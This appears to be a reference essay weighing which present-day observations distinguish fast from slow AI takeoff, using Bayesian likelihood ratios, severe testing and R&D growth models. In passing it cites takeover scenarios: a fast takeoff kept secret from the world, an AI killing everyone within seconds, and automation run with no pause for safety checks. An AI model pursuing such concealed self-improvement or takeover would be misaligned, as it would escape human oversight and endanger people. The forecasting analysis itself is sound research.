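# Which present-day observations discriminate between fast and slow AI takeoff

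## Fast and slow takeoff, and when an observation tells them apart

AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly matching human experts to far exceeding them. AI safety researchers have long disagreed about how long it will last. A takeoff of a few months would leave governments and researchers hardly any time to act on what they saw, while one of several years would let them learn from systems that were powerful but still manageable. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who popularized the term in *Superintelligence* (2014), called a takeoff fast if it lasted minutes, hours or days, moderate if it lasted months or years, and slow if it lasted decades or centuries. Most of today's debate is about takeoffs that Bostrom would call moderate.

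The two hypotheses in this reference are therefore narrower than Bostrom's. *Fast takeoff* means that once AI does most AI research, better software alone compresses several years of progress into about a year or less. *Slow takeoff* means that AI speeds up AI research, but limited compute (computing power), the need for experiments, or diminishing returns spread the same progress over several years or more. Under both hypotheses, AI accelerates AI research. People who expect no great acceleration hold a third view. Much of the evidence cited for fast takeoff counts only against this third view and doesn't help distinguish fast takeoff from slow.

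### From Good's explosion to Christiano's definition

The idea of a takeoff predates the dispute over its speed. The British statistician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines than people can, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. His argument describes a feedback loop but not how fast it runs. The loop peters out if each improvement is much harder to find than the one before, and growth models specify how much harder.

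The dispute over takeoff speed began in late 2008, when the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated it in blog posts. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts; "foom" is slang for very rapid self-improvement by an AI. Yudkowsky argued from natural history that whatever does the improving has so far stayed nearly fixed while its products got better. Natural selection produced cats, for example, but they did not redesign it, and science has not yet rewritten the human brains that built it. An AI that could rewrite its own design would have no such fixed part, and Yudkowsky expected its progress either to stall or to accelerate rapidly.

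Hanson answered with an imaginary company, UberTool, which plans to improve its own tools in private until it can take over the world. He pointed out that Douglas Engelbart had come fairly close to trying this. In 1962 Engelbart saw that computers could help people build better computer tools, and in 1968 his team showed the public a mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. By the early 1970s he had lost most of his funding and his team had dispersed. Hanson concluded that good tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community, so a small group should not expect to get far ahead of everyone else on its own. Economies are full of loops in which one improvement speeds another, and in Hanson's experience these loops nearly always produce ordinary exponential growth.

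Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed less about how long takeoff would last than their reputations suggest. Hanson took Yudkowsky to be forecasting about sixty doublings of capability in roughly a week. Yudkowsky replied that it might take some years to push an AI to the critical point, and that his argument would still hold if the foom then lasted two years. He still maintained that one system, built in one place, would pull ahead of everyone else. When Hanson objected that a two-year foom might give the world a year to notice the AI and destroy it, Yudkowsky answered that projects have kept secrets for two years before.

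Ten years later, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed a definition that outsiders could check. His essay *Takeoff Speeds* (2018) calls takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. World output growing at 3% a year doubles in about 23 years. A four-year doubling needs growth of about 19% a year, and a one-year doubling needs 100%. The four years must be over before the one-year doubling begins. Otherwise they could include that year, and every takeoff would count as slow.

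Christiano's main argument is that a somewhat worse AI is easier to build, so it comes first, and that it would already have nearly as large an effect as the better one. Growth should therefore pass through 30% a year on its way to 3,000%. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) went through Christiano's essay passage by passage, and Yudkowsky rejected even its description of the view it opposes. He expects growth to stay near 5% a year until an AI kills everyone within seconds, so 3,000% never appears in the statistics.

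Christiano's definition has a defect that matters for anyone who wants to use present-day evidence. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* points out that AI could improve steadily for years while it remained a tiny part of the economy, and then dominate output almost at once. A comment under it gives a numerical example. Suppose AI simply substitutes for human work, human output stays at 1, and AI output grows smoothly by a constant factor each year. If AI output triples each year, total output first doubles within a year when AI output goes from 1 to 3 and the total from 2 to 4. Four years before that, the total was close to 1, so with a little human growth it just manages to double in those four years. Tripling is therefore the borderline between fast and slow takeoff. If AI output quadruples each year, the first one-year doubling takes the total from 1.5 to 3, but the total grew only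 by half in the preceding four years, so takeoff is fast by Christiano's definition. If AI output grows two and a half times a year, the total nearly triples in the four years before its first one-year doubling, so takeoff is slow.

History gives little help in calibrating the threshold, because moving the starting date by a century can change whether a case counts. Kokotajlo, writing for the research group AI Impacts, considered a version of the pattern stretched over centuries. World product doubled in the 300 years after 1300, and it had not doubled over the 1,200 years before. He did not count the case because output had doubled within the 1,200 years ending in 1200, then shrunk between 1200 and 1300.

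World output is also a late signal, because it depends on regulation, factories and buyers' habits as well as on what AI can do. The definitions of fast and slow takeoff above therefore use the pace of AI research, where an effect should appear earlier.

### Speed, continuity and prior impact

Debates about takeoff usually involve three things at once. *Speed* is how steep the takeoff is. *Continuity* is whether it departs suddenly from earlier trends. *Prior impact* is how much weaker AI transforms the world before takeoff begins. CeSIA's textbook chapter *Takeoff* treats speed and continuity as separate factors and distinguishes both from timelines, which concern when advanced AI arrives.

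*Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, part of a project that maps the assumptions behind arguments about AI risk, shows how badly the labels "fast" and "slow" sort the participants in the debate. The post summarises the main disputants' public views as follows.

| | Does AI set off an intelligence explosion? | Is there a sudden jump around human level? | How does the economy grow afterwards? |
|---|---|---|---|
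| Yudkowsky | Yes | Yes | Ever faster, with no significant doublings on the way |
| Christiano | Yes | No | Ever faster, with complete intermediate doublings of about a year |
| Hanson | No | No | Doubling every few weeks or months |
| Sceptic | No | No | Doubling over years or longer |

Hanson, the original gradualist, expects an economy that doubles in weeks or months. Christiano agrees with Yudkowsky about the intelligence explosion but disagrees about the jump. The post defines a jump as a rise in capability much quicker than the earlier trend would imply, and counts rapid self-improvement as part of the explosion instead. A takeoff can therefore be both continuous and very steep. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, an article on the researcher Tom Davidson's model, describes a takeoff in which early systems help AI research a little, later ones do the vast majority of the work, and the last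 stages take far less time than the first, with no sudden break in the trend.

An observation can be evidence on one of these disputes and neutral on another. If a new model beats the previous one on some test by four times the usual margin, that is evidence about continuity. It is weak evidence about speed, since a single jump with a known cause, such as a larger training run, need not make the next improvement come sooner. If a company's rate of software improvement doubles over two years along a smooth curve, with staff and computing power held constant, that is strong evidence about speed. It has no bearing on continuity, or perhaps counts slightly against a break.

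The mismatches do the most harm when the observation concerns prior impact. If world output is still growing at its usual rate shortly before AI can do most research, that is evidence against Christiano's expectation about the world before takeoff. It is not evidence against slow takeoff as defined here, which is the claim that compute and experiments limit software progress. Yudkowsky argued in 2021 that even capable AI could have weak economic effects. People could already design a vaccine in a day, he said, and bureaucracy took up the rest of the time, so an AI that designed one in an hour would change very little. Anyone who accepts this argument should expect little change in output growth whether takeoff is fast or slow.

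People also confuse takeoff speed with timelines. Christiano had written that slow takeoff means AI has a larger impact sooner. Yudkowsky objected that we can't count back from the date of superintelligence as if it were fixed, and that people who expect slow takeoff usually expect large effects to come later, measured from the present. Both remarks can be true. Rapid progress today is a reason to expect human-level AI soon, but reaching human-level research soon is not by itself evidence of how fast AI will improve afterwards. Many readers treat today's progress as a sign of both.

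### The likelihood ratio and the weight of evidence

The *likelihood ratio* of an observation is its probability if one hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the rival is true. In this reference fast takeoff always goes on top:

likelihood ratio = P(observation | fast) ÷ P(observation | slow)

By Bayes' theorem, the odds in favour of fast takeoff after an observation equal the odds before it, multiplied by the ratio of the observation's probability under fast takeoff to its probability under slow takeoff.

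Suppose a reader gives fast takeoff a 30% chance and slow takeoff 70%, leaving the third view aside. This is a fairly ordinary starting point; *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an account of the later debate, reports that even Christiano put about a third on fast takeoff by his own definition. The reader then learns of an observation that had probability 0.6 under fast takeoff and 0.3 under slow. The ratio of 2 doubles the odds of fast takeoff from about 0.43 (0.3 to 0.7) to about 0.86, which is a credence of 46%. The reader still considers slow takeoff slightly more likely, even after an observation that most people would call strong support for fast takeoff.

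How far an observation shifts the reader between the two views depends only on the ratio of its probabilities under them. Probabilities of 0.06 and 0.03 would have shifted the reader by the same amount, so a finding can be unlikely on both views and still discriminate between them.

I. J. Good, who proposed the intelligence explosion, also developed a convenient way to measure evidence. He and Alan Turing added up evidence on a logarithmic scale while working on German naval codes during the Second World War. In *Probability and the Weighing of Evidence* (1950), Good developed the logarithm of the likelihood ratio as the *weight of evidence*. In base 2, the unit is the bit: a ratio of 2 is one bit in favour of fast takeoff, a ratio of one half is one bit against it, and a ratio of 1 is zero bits. For the reader who starts at 30%, the conversion is as follows.

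| Likelihood ratio | Weight in bits | Credence in fast takeoff afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1 | 18% |
| 1 | 0 | 30% |
| 1.5 | 0.6 | 39% |
| 2 | 1 | 46% |
| 4 | 2 | 63% |
| 10 | 3.3 | 81% |

To reach 90% the reader would need a combined ratio of 21, or about 4.4 bits.

Growth in training compute, the computing power used to train a model, is by contrast weak evidence, because both sides expected it. It is one of the best documented facts about AI, and people on every side cite it. But if it had probability 0.95 under both fast and slow takeoff, the ratio is 1 and the reader stays at 30%. Even at 0.95 under fast and 0.90 under slow, the reader moves only to 31%. When both sides expect something, the reader can learn more from its absence. With that second pair of figures, a halt in compute growth would have had probability 0.05 under fast takeoff and 0.10 under slow, a ratio of one half,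 and the reader would have dropped to 18%.

Readers can check their own honesty by working out how they would have updated if the observation had not appeared. In the example with probabilities 0.6 and 0.3, the probability of it not appearing was 0.4 under fast takeoff and 0.7 under slow, so its absence would have lowered the reader's probability of fast takeoff from 30% to about 20%, whereas its appearance raises it to 46%. The average of these two results, weighted by how probable each outcome was beforehand, is exactly the original 30%. Someone who would have become more confident of fast takeoff whichever way a result came out has therefore made a mistake.

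Choosing the two probabilities is hard, as the oldest piece of evidence in the debate shows. Humans have vastly more technology than chimpanzees despite modest biological differences. Yudkowsky takes this as evidence for sudden jumps, since a small addition to the brain apparently produced competence in many new fields at once. Christiano replies that evolution did not select for technology, so the leap in technological ability was a side effect, whereas AI developers will be trying to make every model useful. He adds that the prior probability of this explanation limits how much the leap can change anyone's view.

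Suppose that someone who expects gradual progress gave the side-effect explanation probability *s* before looking at the evidence. If the explanation would have made the leap certain, the leap had a probability of at least *s* on the gradual view. Its probability on the sudden view is at most 1, so the likelihood ratio favouring the sudden view is at most 1/*s*. At *s* = 0.5, human prehistory provides at most one bit of evidence for the sudden view. Yudkowsky's rejoinder in effect denies that the explanation makes the leap certain. He argues that evolution's indifference to technology does not explain why there is a design, a few genes away from a chimpanzee, that generalises so widely. The existence of that design is a fact about what designs are possible, so it holds for AI developers too. Both men accept that the leap happened, but they disagree about how probable it was on the gradual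 view.

### Severe tests

The likelihood ratio takes the observation as given and asks which hypothesis made it more probable. The philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo begins elsewhere, with the procedure that produced the result. In *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing* (2018) Mayo argues that agreement between data and a claim is worthless if the method would have found agreement anyway, and labels such cases "bad evidence, no test". A claim passes a *severe test* if it would probably have failed had it been false. One can apply the requirement in four steps:

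1. State the claim precisely enough that it could be false, and say in what way.
2. Check that the result agrees with the claim.
3. Suppose the claim false, and work out how probable it was that the same procedure would have given a result that agrees less well with it. That probability is the severity of the test.
4. Accept the claim as well tested only if the severity is high.

Suppose an analyst claims that progress on a benchmark, a standard set of test problems, has recently sped up. If the analyst chose the benchmark in advance, and chance alone would produce so large an apparent speed-up only 5% of the time, the severity is 0.95. If the analyst instead looked at twenty unrelated benchmarks and reported the one that showed the speed-up, the probability that at least one would show it by chance alone is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The severity falls to 0.36, although the published chart is identical.

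A calculation that used only the published chart would give the same likelihood ratio both times. Severity depends on results that could have occurred but didn't, and so on how the analyst searched, what they left out and when they stopped. It uses no prior probabilities. It also concerns one claim and the ways that claim could be wrong, whereas a likelihood ratio compares two hypotheses and can favour one even when both are bad. The statistician George Barnard gave the extreme case in 1972. For any result, one can propose that things had to turn out that way, which gives the result a probability of 1. A story about takeoff written in 2026 to fit that year's events gets a high likelihood in the same way.

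Hanson once tried to test Yudkowsky's theory against the past, but the poor fit he found is weak grounds for rejecting it. As Hanson read the theory, life's largest accelerations should have come with natural selection and human culture, and the next largest with cells, sex, writing and science. His comparison, included in Hanson and Yudkowsky, used five landmarks of the fossil record, from the first cells 3.8 billion years ago to the first animals 0.6 billion years ago. Perhaps two of the five belonged to the second rank and none to the first. But Hanson granted that the record was too patchy to match the true order closely, so the same mismatch could easily have appeared even if the theory were correct.

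Vague hypotheses do badly by both standards. If there are five possible speeds of AI progress over the coming year, a sharp hypothesis might give a probability of 0.6 to one speed and 0.1 to each of the others, while a vague one gives 0.2 to each. If the speed favored by the sharp hypothesis occurs, the evidence supports that hypothesis over the vague one by three to one. If any other speed occurs, the evidence supports the vague hypothesis by two to one, which is the most it can gain. It would gain less against a less sharp rival. On Mayo's account the vague hypothesis does even worse, because no speed of progress could have counted against it, so none has tested it.

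Both camps have been vague in places. In *Hard Takeoff*, Yudkowsky (2008) predicted that AI would go "foom" but declined to give a quantitative trajectory. A commenter objected that someone who cannot calculate the speed cannot rule out six months while allowing an hour or a day. Yudkowsky replied that one can be unable to say exactly where an asteroid will go and still know that the gap it must pass through to hit the Earth is small. The gap represents the narrow range of speeds at which self-improvement would be convenient for humans.

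That is a fair answer about what happens after the threshold, which Yudkowsky placed roughly where an AI understands AI theory as human researchers do. The hypothesis rules out a range of gradual outcomes after that point, and a few years of watching AI do AI research could refute it. But it rules out very little before the threshold. In 2021 Yudkowsky guaranteed that after any fast takeoff somebody would look back and find earlier systems that "presaged the final system". Similarly, the first nuclear reactor was not quite critical an hour before it became critical. If precursors are certain on both views, then finding some in 2026 has a likelihood ratio of 1.

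Christiano's side is open to the same complaint. Nearly any technology looks gradual if you can choose what to measure after the fact. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, combined mostly familiar techniques but broke the trend in playing strength. A gradualist can cite the techniques and a believer in jumps can cite the playing strength, each claiming success without having made a prediction that could have failed.

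### The Bayesian reply, and a division of labour

Bayesians have an answer to most of this. They say the analyst who searched twenty benchmarks has misdescribed the evidence, which is that somebody looked at twenty charts and published the most striking. That was likely whether or not progress sped up, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. Barnard's hypothesis fits the result perfectly, but it gets only a share of a small prior probability, because before the result came in there was one such hypothesis for every possible result. On this view, a severe test is an observation that has a large likelihood ratio when described in full.

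They also object that severity ignores how plausible the claim was to begin with, a complaint the philosopher Colin Howson pressed against Mayo. Suppose a claim has a prior probability of 1%, and a test passes it 95% of the time if it is true and 5% of the time if it is false. A pass has a severity of 0.95, but the claim is still only 16% probable. Mayo replies that how often claims of some kind turn out to be true is a different matter from how well anybody has tested this one, and that for most scientific hypotheses the prior is made up anyway.

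The replies leave some of the disagreement unresolved. If a laboratory repeats an experiment until the result looks impressive, a strict Bayesian who can see every run draws conclusions from the runs and ignores why the laboratory stopped. Mayo counts the stopping rule against the result. Readers of AI research seldom see every run, so both schools give them much the same advice, which is to find out how a result was selected before deciding what it means.

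The objection about priors is especially strong for takeoff. Nobody can severely test fast takeoff itself in 2026, because it is a claim about what happens after AI does most AI research. Researchers can severely test smaller claims, such as that a tool makes programmers faster or that a trend has steepened. We therefore use severity to judge how far to believe the smaller claim, and the likelihood ratio to judge how much that claim, if true, favours fast takeoff over slow. The claim that training compute is growing passes severe tests easily, but it is almost no evidence for one kind of takeoff over the other. An employee's impression that AI has tripled the pace of a laboratory's research could be strong evidence for fast takeoff if it were accurate, but people may well report such an impression whether or not the pace has changed.

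Linking the smaller claim to the hypothesis always requires a further premise, such as how much faster programming speeds up research as a whole. A failed prediction therefore never shows which premise was wrong, a difficulty philosophers call the Duhem–Quine problem. It also means that the two probabilities in a likelihood ratio are averages over premises people disagree about. The ratios in later sections are this reference's own estimates, and a reader with other premises should change them.

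### Why the ratios cannot simply be multiplied

With five observations that each favour fast takeoff by two to one, it is tempting to multiply. The product is 32, and it would carry the reader from 30% to 93%. The multiplication is valid only if the observations are independent given each hypothesis, meaning that someone who already knew which hypothesis was true could not use one observation to predict another. In general the probability of two observations together is

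P(A and B | fast) = P(A | fast) × P(B | A and fast)

and likewise for slow takeoff. What the second observation adds is the ratio of its probabilities once the first is already known.

Suppose a steep rise on one coding benchmark, A, has a probability of 0.6 under fast takeoff and 0.3 under slow, a likelihood ratio of 2. A steep rise on a second coding benchmark, B, in the same months and with the same models, would also have a ratio of 2 if taken alone. But anyone who has seen A will expect B under either hypothesis, with a probability of perhaps 0.90 under fast takeoff and 0.85 under slow. B therefore multiplies the ratio by only 1.06, which gives the pair a ratio of about 2.1, rather than the 4 they would have if they were independent. Three more benchmarks of the same kind bring the ratio to about 2.5. A reader who began with a 30% probability of fast takeoff would then be at 52%, whereas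 treating all five results as independent would give 93%.

Observations about AI share an unusual number of causes. A handful of companies train the leading models, a single new model can move dozens of benchmarks in the same week, and growth in compute affects nearly every measure. The measurements also overlap, since several well-known indices include the same tests, and a company that reports faster research often developed the model it credits. Occasionally, two dependent findings are stronger evidence together than their separate likelihood ratios imply. A large rise in the output of AI-written code means little alone, as does a flat rate of progress in new models. Together they are better evidence that something other than programming labour is holding research back, as slow takeoff predicts. Before combining two ratios, one has to ask how surprising the second observation would be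 to someone who already knew the first.

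## What growth models predict before and after AI takes over AI research

Estimating how probable an observation is under fast or slow takeoff requires a model of how research effort turns into better AI. Most such models start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. The equation has a parameter for how much harder each improvement is to find than the one before, which Good's argument left unspecified.

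### The equation and the condition on r

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, write the equation like this:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

*A* is the quality of AI software. It rises when a new system does the same work with less computing power, or does work that older systems couldn't do. dA/dt is the improvement per unit of time. *E* is effective research labour, meaning the number of researchers, human or artificial, adjusted for their speed and ability. The exponent λ (lambda) describes what happens when more of them work at once. If λ is 1, twice the labour finds twice as many improvements. If it is 0.7, twice the labour finds only 1.6 times as many, because researchers duplicate each other's work and wait for each other's results. The exponent β (beta) describes how much harder improvements become to find as software gets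 better, which is easier to see after dividing both sides by *A*:

growth rate of A = E^λ ÷ A^β

With β at 1, software that is twice as good improves at half the percentage rate, unless labour grows to make up for it.

While humans do the research, *E* grows because companies hire. If *E* grows steadily, software growth settles at λ/β times the growth rate of labour. This ratio is the returns to research effort, *r*. An *r* of 1.4 means software doubles 1.4 times whenever cumulative research effort doubles.

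Now suppose that AI does all the research, and that compute stays fixed. Chan and colleagues set E = kA, where *k* is a constant, so that labour grows in proportion to software quality. This is natural if *A* measures how cheaply an AI runs, because a doubling then lets a company run twice as many copies on the same chips. It is less natural if *A* measures how cheaply a company can train an AI to a given level. A doubling then produces a more capable researcher, and Chan and colleagues call it potentially questionable to count that as two researchers. Substituting kA for E gives

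growth rate of A = k^λ × A^(λ−β)

If λ is larger than β, so that *r* is above 1, better software raises the growth rate, which in turn produces better software sooner. Progress then keeps speeding up even with human labour, compute and other outside inputs fixed, which economists who study AI call self-sustaining acceleration. If *r* is exactly 1, growth is exponential. If *r* is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last.

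### A fast case and a slow case

Chan and colleagues average estimates for three subfields of AI and get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so *r* is about 1.39. The growth rate is then proportional to A^0.39. Each doubling of *A* multiplies it by 2^0.39, or 1.31, and the next doubling takes about 76% as long. For the first doubling they use 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how long software improvements take to double training efficiency. A tenfold growth rate needs log₂(10) ÷ 0.39, or about 8.5, doublings. They round up to nine and add up the series:

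4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) ÷ (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

At that point, what is now a year of progress would take about five weeks.

In a slow case with the invented values λ = 0.7 and β = 1.0, *r* is 0.7, the growth rate is proportional to A^(−0.3), and each doubling takes 23% longer than the one before.

| Doubling after full automation | Fast case: length in months | Fast case: months elapsed | Slow case: length in months | Slow case: months elapsed |
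|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 2nd | 3.4 | 7.9 | 5.5 | 10.0 |
| 3rd | 2.6 | 10.6 | 6.8 | 16.9 |
| 5th | 1.5 | 14.1 | 10.3 | 35.6 |
| 9th | 0.5 | 17 | 23.8 | 107 |

Nine doublings make software about 500 times better. They take less than a year and a half in the fast case and almost nine years in the slow one.

A reader can accept both of Chan and colleagues' numbers and still arrive at the slow case by holding that labour and experiments matter equally. Chan and colleagues leave experiment compute, the computing power that researchers use to test ideas, out of this calculation. If research input is instead the square root of labour times the square root of experiment compute, and compute can't grow, then doubling the labour multiplies research input by only about 1.4. A λ of 1.40 then behaves like one of 0.70. The essay *Lossy self-improvement* gives another reason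 for a low λ, which is that loss and repetition increase as a company puts more compute and agents on a problem.

Chan and colleagues' λ of 1.40 is also surprisingly high. In Jones's model, λ reflects researchers getting in each other's way and is at most 1, as Ord (2026) explains in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. At 1.40, twice as many researchers would find 2.6 times as many improvements. Chan and colleagues suggest distrusting such estimates because compute grew rapidly over the years the data cover, so some gains attributed to researchers may have come from compute. The exact value of λ matters because λ − β determines how quickly the pace rises, whereas *r* determines only whether it rises. With *r* still at 1.39 but λ reduced to 1, reaching tenfold speed would take about 23 months instead of 17.

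### Why the two cases look alike beforehand

As long as humans do the work and their numbers grow steadily, software can double every 4.5 months in either case. To sustain that pace, research labour has to double about every 6.2 months in the fast case and about every 3.2 months in the slow one. In principle, historical data on staff and software can therefore tell the cases apart. The central estimates of *r* that Chan and colleagues cite range from 1.2 to 1.9, with wide margins of error.

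Some popular arguments for slow takeoff are much weaker in light of these models, because they cite facts that hold in both the fast and slow cases. Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, argues among other things that keeping up the present pace takes exponentially more resources, but labour has to keep doubling in both cases. Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, reports that the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas fitted a growth model to AI and concluded that ideas are probably getting harder to find. In the equation, that only means β is above zero, and β is about 1 in the fast case too. The growing difficulty of finding ideas counts against fast takeoff only if it outpaces what the extra labour can compensate for.

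Both cases also allow a temporary speed-up when AI starts to help. Suppose AI tools suddenly make every researcher four times as effective and then stop improving, while companies go on hiring as before. In the slow case, the pace of software progress jumps to 4^0.7, or 2.6, times its old value. But better software is harder to improve, so the pace sinks back, and after a year it is only about 11% above the old trend. Software stays roughly six months ahead of where it would have been. In the fast case, the pace jumps about sevenfold and the lasting lead is about a year, but the pace sinks back in much the same way.

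Either the fast or the slow case could therefore produce a measured speed-up. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) reports that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated that progress at the AI company Anthropic had roughly doubled in pace and that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Doubling the pace takes about 1.6 times the effective labour with the fast case's λ and 2.7 times with the slow case's, so such a speed-up is somewhat easier to get in the fast case.

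Acceleration can sustain itself before AI does all the research, but only in the fast case. If AI and human labour simply add up, and AI supplies a share *s* of the total, a 1% improvement in software raises total labour by *s*%. The growth rate then rises with software quality if λ × s is greater than β, or equivalently if *s* is greater than 1/r. AI would therefore have to supply more than 72% of effective labour with Chan and colleagues' numbers, and more than 143% with the slow numbers, which is impossible. Both cases therefore predict a loop too weak to sustain itself while AI does less than nearly three quarters of the work.

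A pace of progress that keeps rising while staff, compute and other inputs stay fixed would distinguish the fast case from the slow one. In the fast case, the third doubling after full automation is over before the eleventh month, while in the slow case it has barely begun by then and takes nearly seven months. But companies won't hold their inputs fixed, and both staff and chips have recently been growing about threefold a year. An analyst therefore has to estimate how much progress this growth would have produced on its own, and an error in that estimate can hide an acceleration or create a false one.

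### How strong the loop is now

Even so, researchers can try to measure how far the present loop is from sustaining itself. The most explicit attempt so far is *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), led by the economist Tom Cunningham of METR. It traces every path by which better algorithms lead to further improvements, multiplies the percentage responses along each path, and adds the results. If algorithms that are 1% better raise the rate of discovery by more than 1% in total, with outside inputs fixed, growth accelerates. The fully automated model above has two paths. Existing software makes new improvements easier or harder to find, which contributes 1 − β, and it supplies more labour, which contributes λ. The total is above 1 exactly when λ is greater than β.

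For today's mixture of human and AI researchers, Cunningham and colleagues rearrange the condition into a product of three factors, which has to be greater than 1:

return to research × research effort gained per unit of capability × capability gained per unit of algorithmic efficiency

Here *r* is again the return to research, but research effort now includes compute as well as labour. Cunningham and colleagues set *r* at about 1 because algorithmic efficiency (the inverse of the training compute needed for a given capability) has roughly tripled each year, as have staff and experiment compute.

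They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a scale that the research group Epoch AI built from many benchmarks. Across models, multiplying training compute by *e* (about 2.7) goes with roughly 6.5 more ECI points, and they assume that better algorithms work just like more compute. The remaining factor, the research effort gained per ECI point, must then exceed 1/6.5, or about 15%. Doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points, and at 15% per point, that doubles research effort. With a return of 1, doubled effort is just enough to keep up the pace as improvements get harder to find. For example, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Opus 4.7, so to meet the threshold, the switch would have had to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

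Cunningham and colleagues have only a rough figure for the actual gain. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 alongside its coding agent, Claude Code. At that time, nobody had firmly shown that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic staff later reported in a survey that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points works out to about 9% a point (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09). They conclude that the loop is not yet self-sustaining, though it appears to be getting stronger.

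Naam, whose chart of the loop's strength cites the same model, concludes that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. A 9% gain, by contrast, falls short of the 15% threshold by a factor of less than two. Different inputs could easily explain this discrepancy. The fourfold figure is a labour uplift, meaning how many times faster people would have to work without AI to match their output with it, and labour is only one part of research. Cunningham and colleagues list one estimate that researchers' pay is about a third of the cost of developing a model. If research effort responds to labour in that proportion, a fourfold uplift multiplies effort by only 1.6, the cube root of 4. They also cite a METR survey in which technical workers estimated a lower gain for themselves, between 1.4 and 2 times. The table keeps the return to research at 1 and changes only these two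 inputs.

| Labour uplift over 16 ECI points | Labour's weight in research | Research effort gained per point | How many times stronger the loop must be |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times | all | 9% | 1.8 |
| 2 times | all | 4% | 3.6 |
| 4 times | one third | 3% | 5.3 |
| 2 times | one third | 1.4% | 10.7 |

Counting labour as a third of research is enough to reproduce Naam's range almost exactly. It is also the better way to count, because Cunningham and colleagues say that research output rises by less than the uplift on human tasks, and that the fourfold figure is very likely too high. So if the return to research is about 1, Naam's estimate of the gap is more realistic than the comparison of 9% with 15% suggests.

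That proviso matters because the threshold is 15% divided by the return. With Chan and colleagues' *r* of 1.39, the threshold falls to 11%. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate that algorithmic efficiency, counted across the whole development process, improves tenfold a year. That would make the return about 2.1 and the threshold 7%, so even their 9% would exceed it. Other evidence suggests a higher threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on running AI coders had grown a hundredfold in six months. If research inputs are growing much faster than threefold a year, the return is lower, which raises the threshold.

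The 9% is also an average over more than a year, whereas the condition concerns the latest step. Suppose that uplift rose from nothing to 1.4 times over the first eight points and then to 4 times over the last eight. The average would still be 9%, but the gain over the second half would be 13% a point. The trend in this number is therefore more useful than its level for telling fast from slow takeoff, because a loop that is too weak today is consistent with both. If the gain per point kept rising past the threshold as AI took over more of the work, that would be hard to reconcile with an *r* of 0.7.

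Even a crossing might not last. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to be better at improving some parts of AI development than others, causing what they call growth spurts. Suppose that training has two parts, each costing one unit, and that AI can improve only one of them. Making that part a hundred times cheaper only about halves the total cost, from 2 units to 1.01, and further work on it will gain almost nothing. Some parts also have little room for improvement. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double in speed. An acceleration that lasted through several such doublings would be much stronger evidence than one that appeared in a single year.

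### How large the jump could be

Chan and colleagues start their fast case from today's pace. Full automation might instead begin with a jump, because a company could suddenly put far more researchers to work. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* keeps this initial speed-up apart from the question of whether progress goes on accelerating. Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden combined the two in a simulation, Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). They imagine replacing each human researcher at an AI company with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast, which gives 900 times the labour. Compute stays constant, and nobody pauses to check for safety. They then draw three main numbers at random, many times over:

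- The initial speed-up of software progress is between 2 and 32 times, with a median of 8.
- The returns to research effort, reduced to allow for fixed compute, are between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2.
- Software can improve by a further 6 to 16 factors of ten before it reaches its limits.

The results, as Forethought rounds them, are these:

| Amount of AI progress at recent rates | Probability that it fits into a year | Probability that it fits into four months |
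|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 60% | 40% |
| At least 10 years | 20% | 10% |

The 60% is close to a direct estimate of the probability of fast takeoff as defined here, given full automation. The standard is demanding because Davidson and Houlden attribute only half of recent progress to software and the other half to growing compute. Three years of overall progress from software alone therefore requires six years' worth of software progress.

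Davidson and Houlden's inputs rest largely on judgement, as they acknowledge. For the initial speed-up, they draw partly on another paper's survey, in which five AI researchers estimated that overall progress would speed up by 2 to 20 times. Davidson and Houlden's own median of 8 implies steep diminishing returns, because an eightfold gain from 900 times the labour corresponds to an exponent of about 0.3. Chan and colleagues' exponent of 1.40 would give a speed-up of nearly 14,000 times, which shows that extrapolating that exponent far beyond the data is unsafe. They also warn of this, because researchers have tested such models on growth of a few per cent a year.

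In a typical run of the simulation, progress doesn't accelerate for long. Davidson and Houlden make *r* fall by the same amount with each doubling of software, until it reaches zero at the limit. If *r* starts at 1.2, it drops below 1 after a sixth of the doublings. If the limit is ten orders of magnitude away, or about 33 doublings, progress accelerates for five or six doublings and then slows. Much of the compression therefore comes from the jump at the start.

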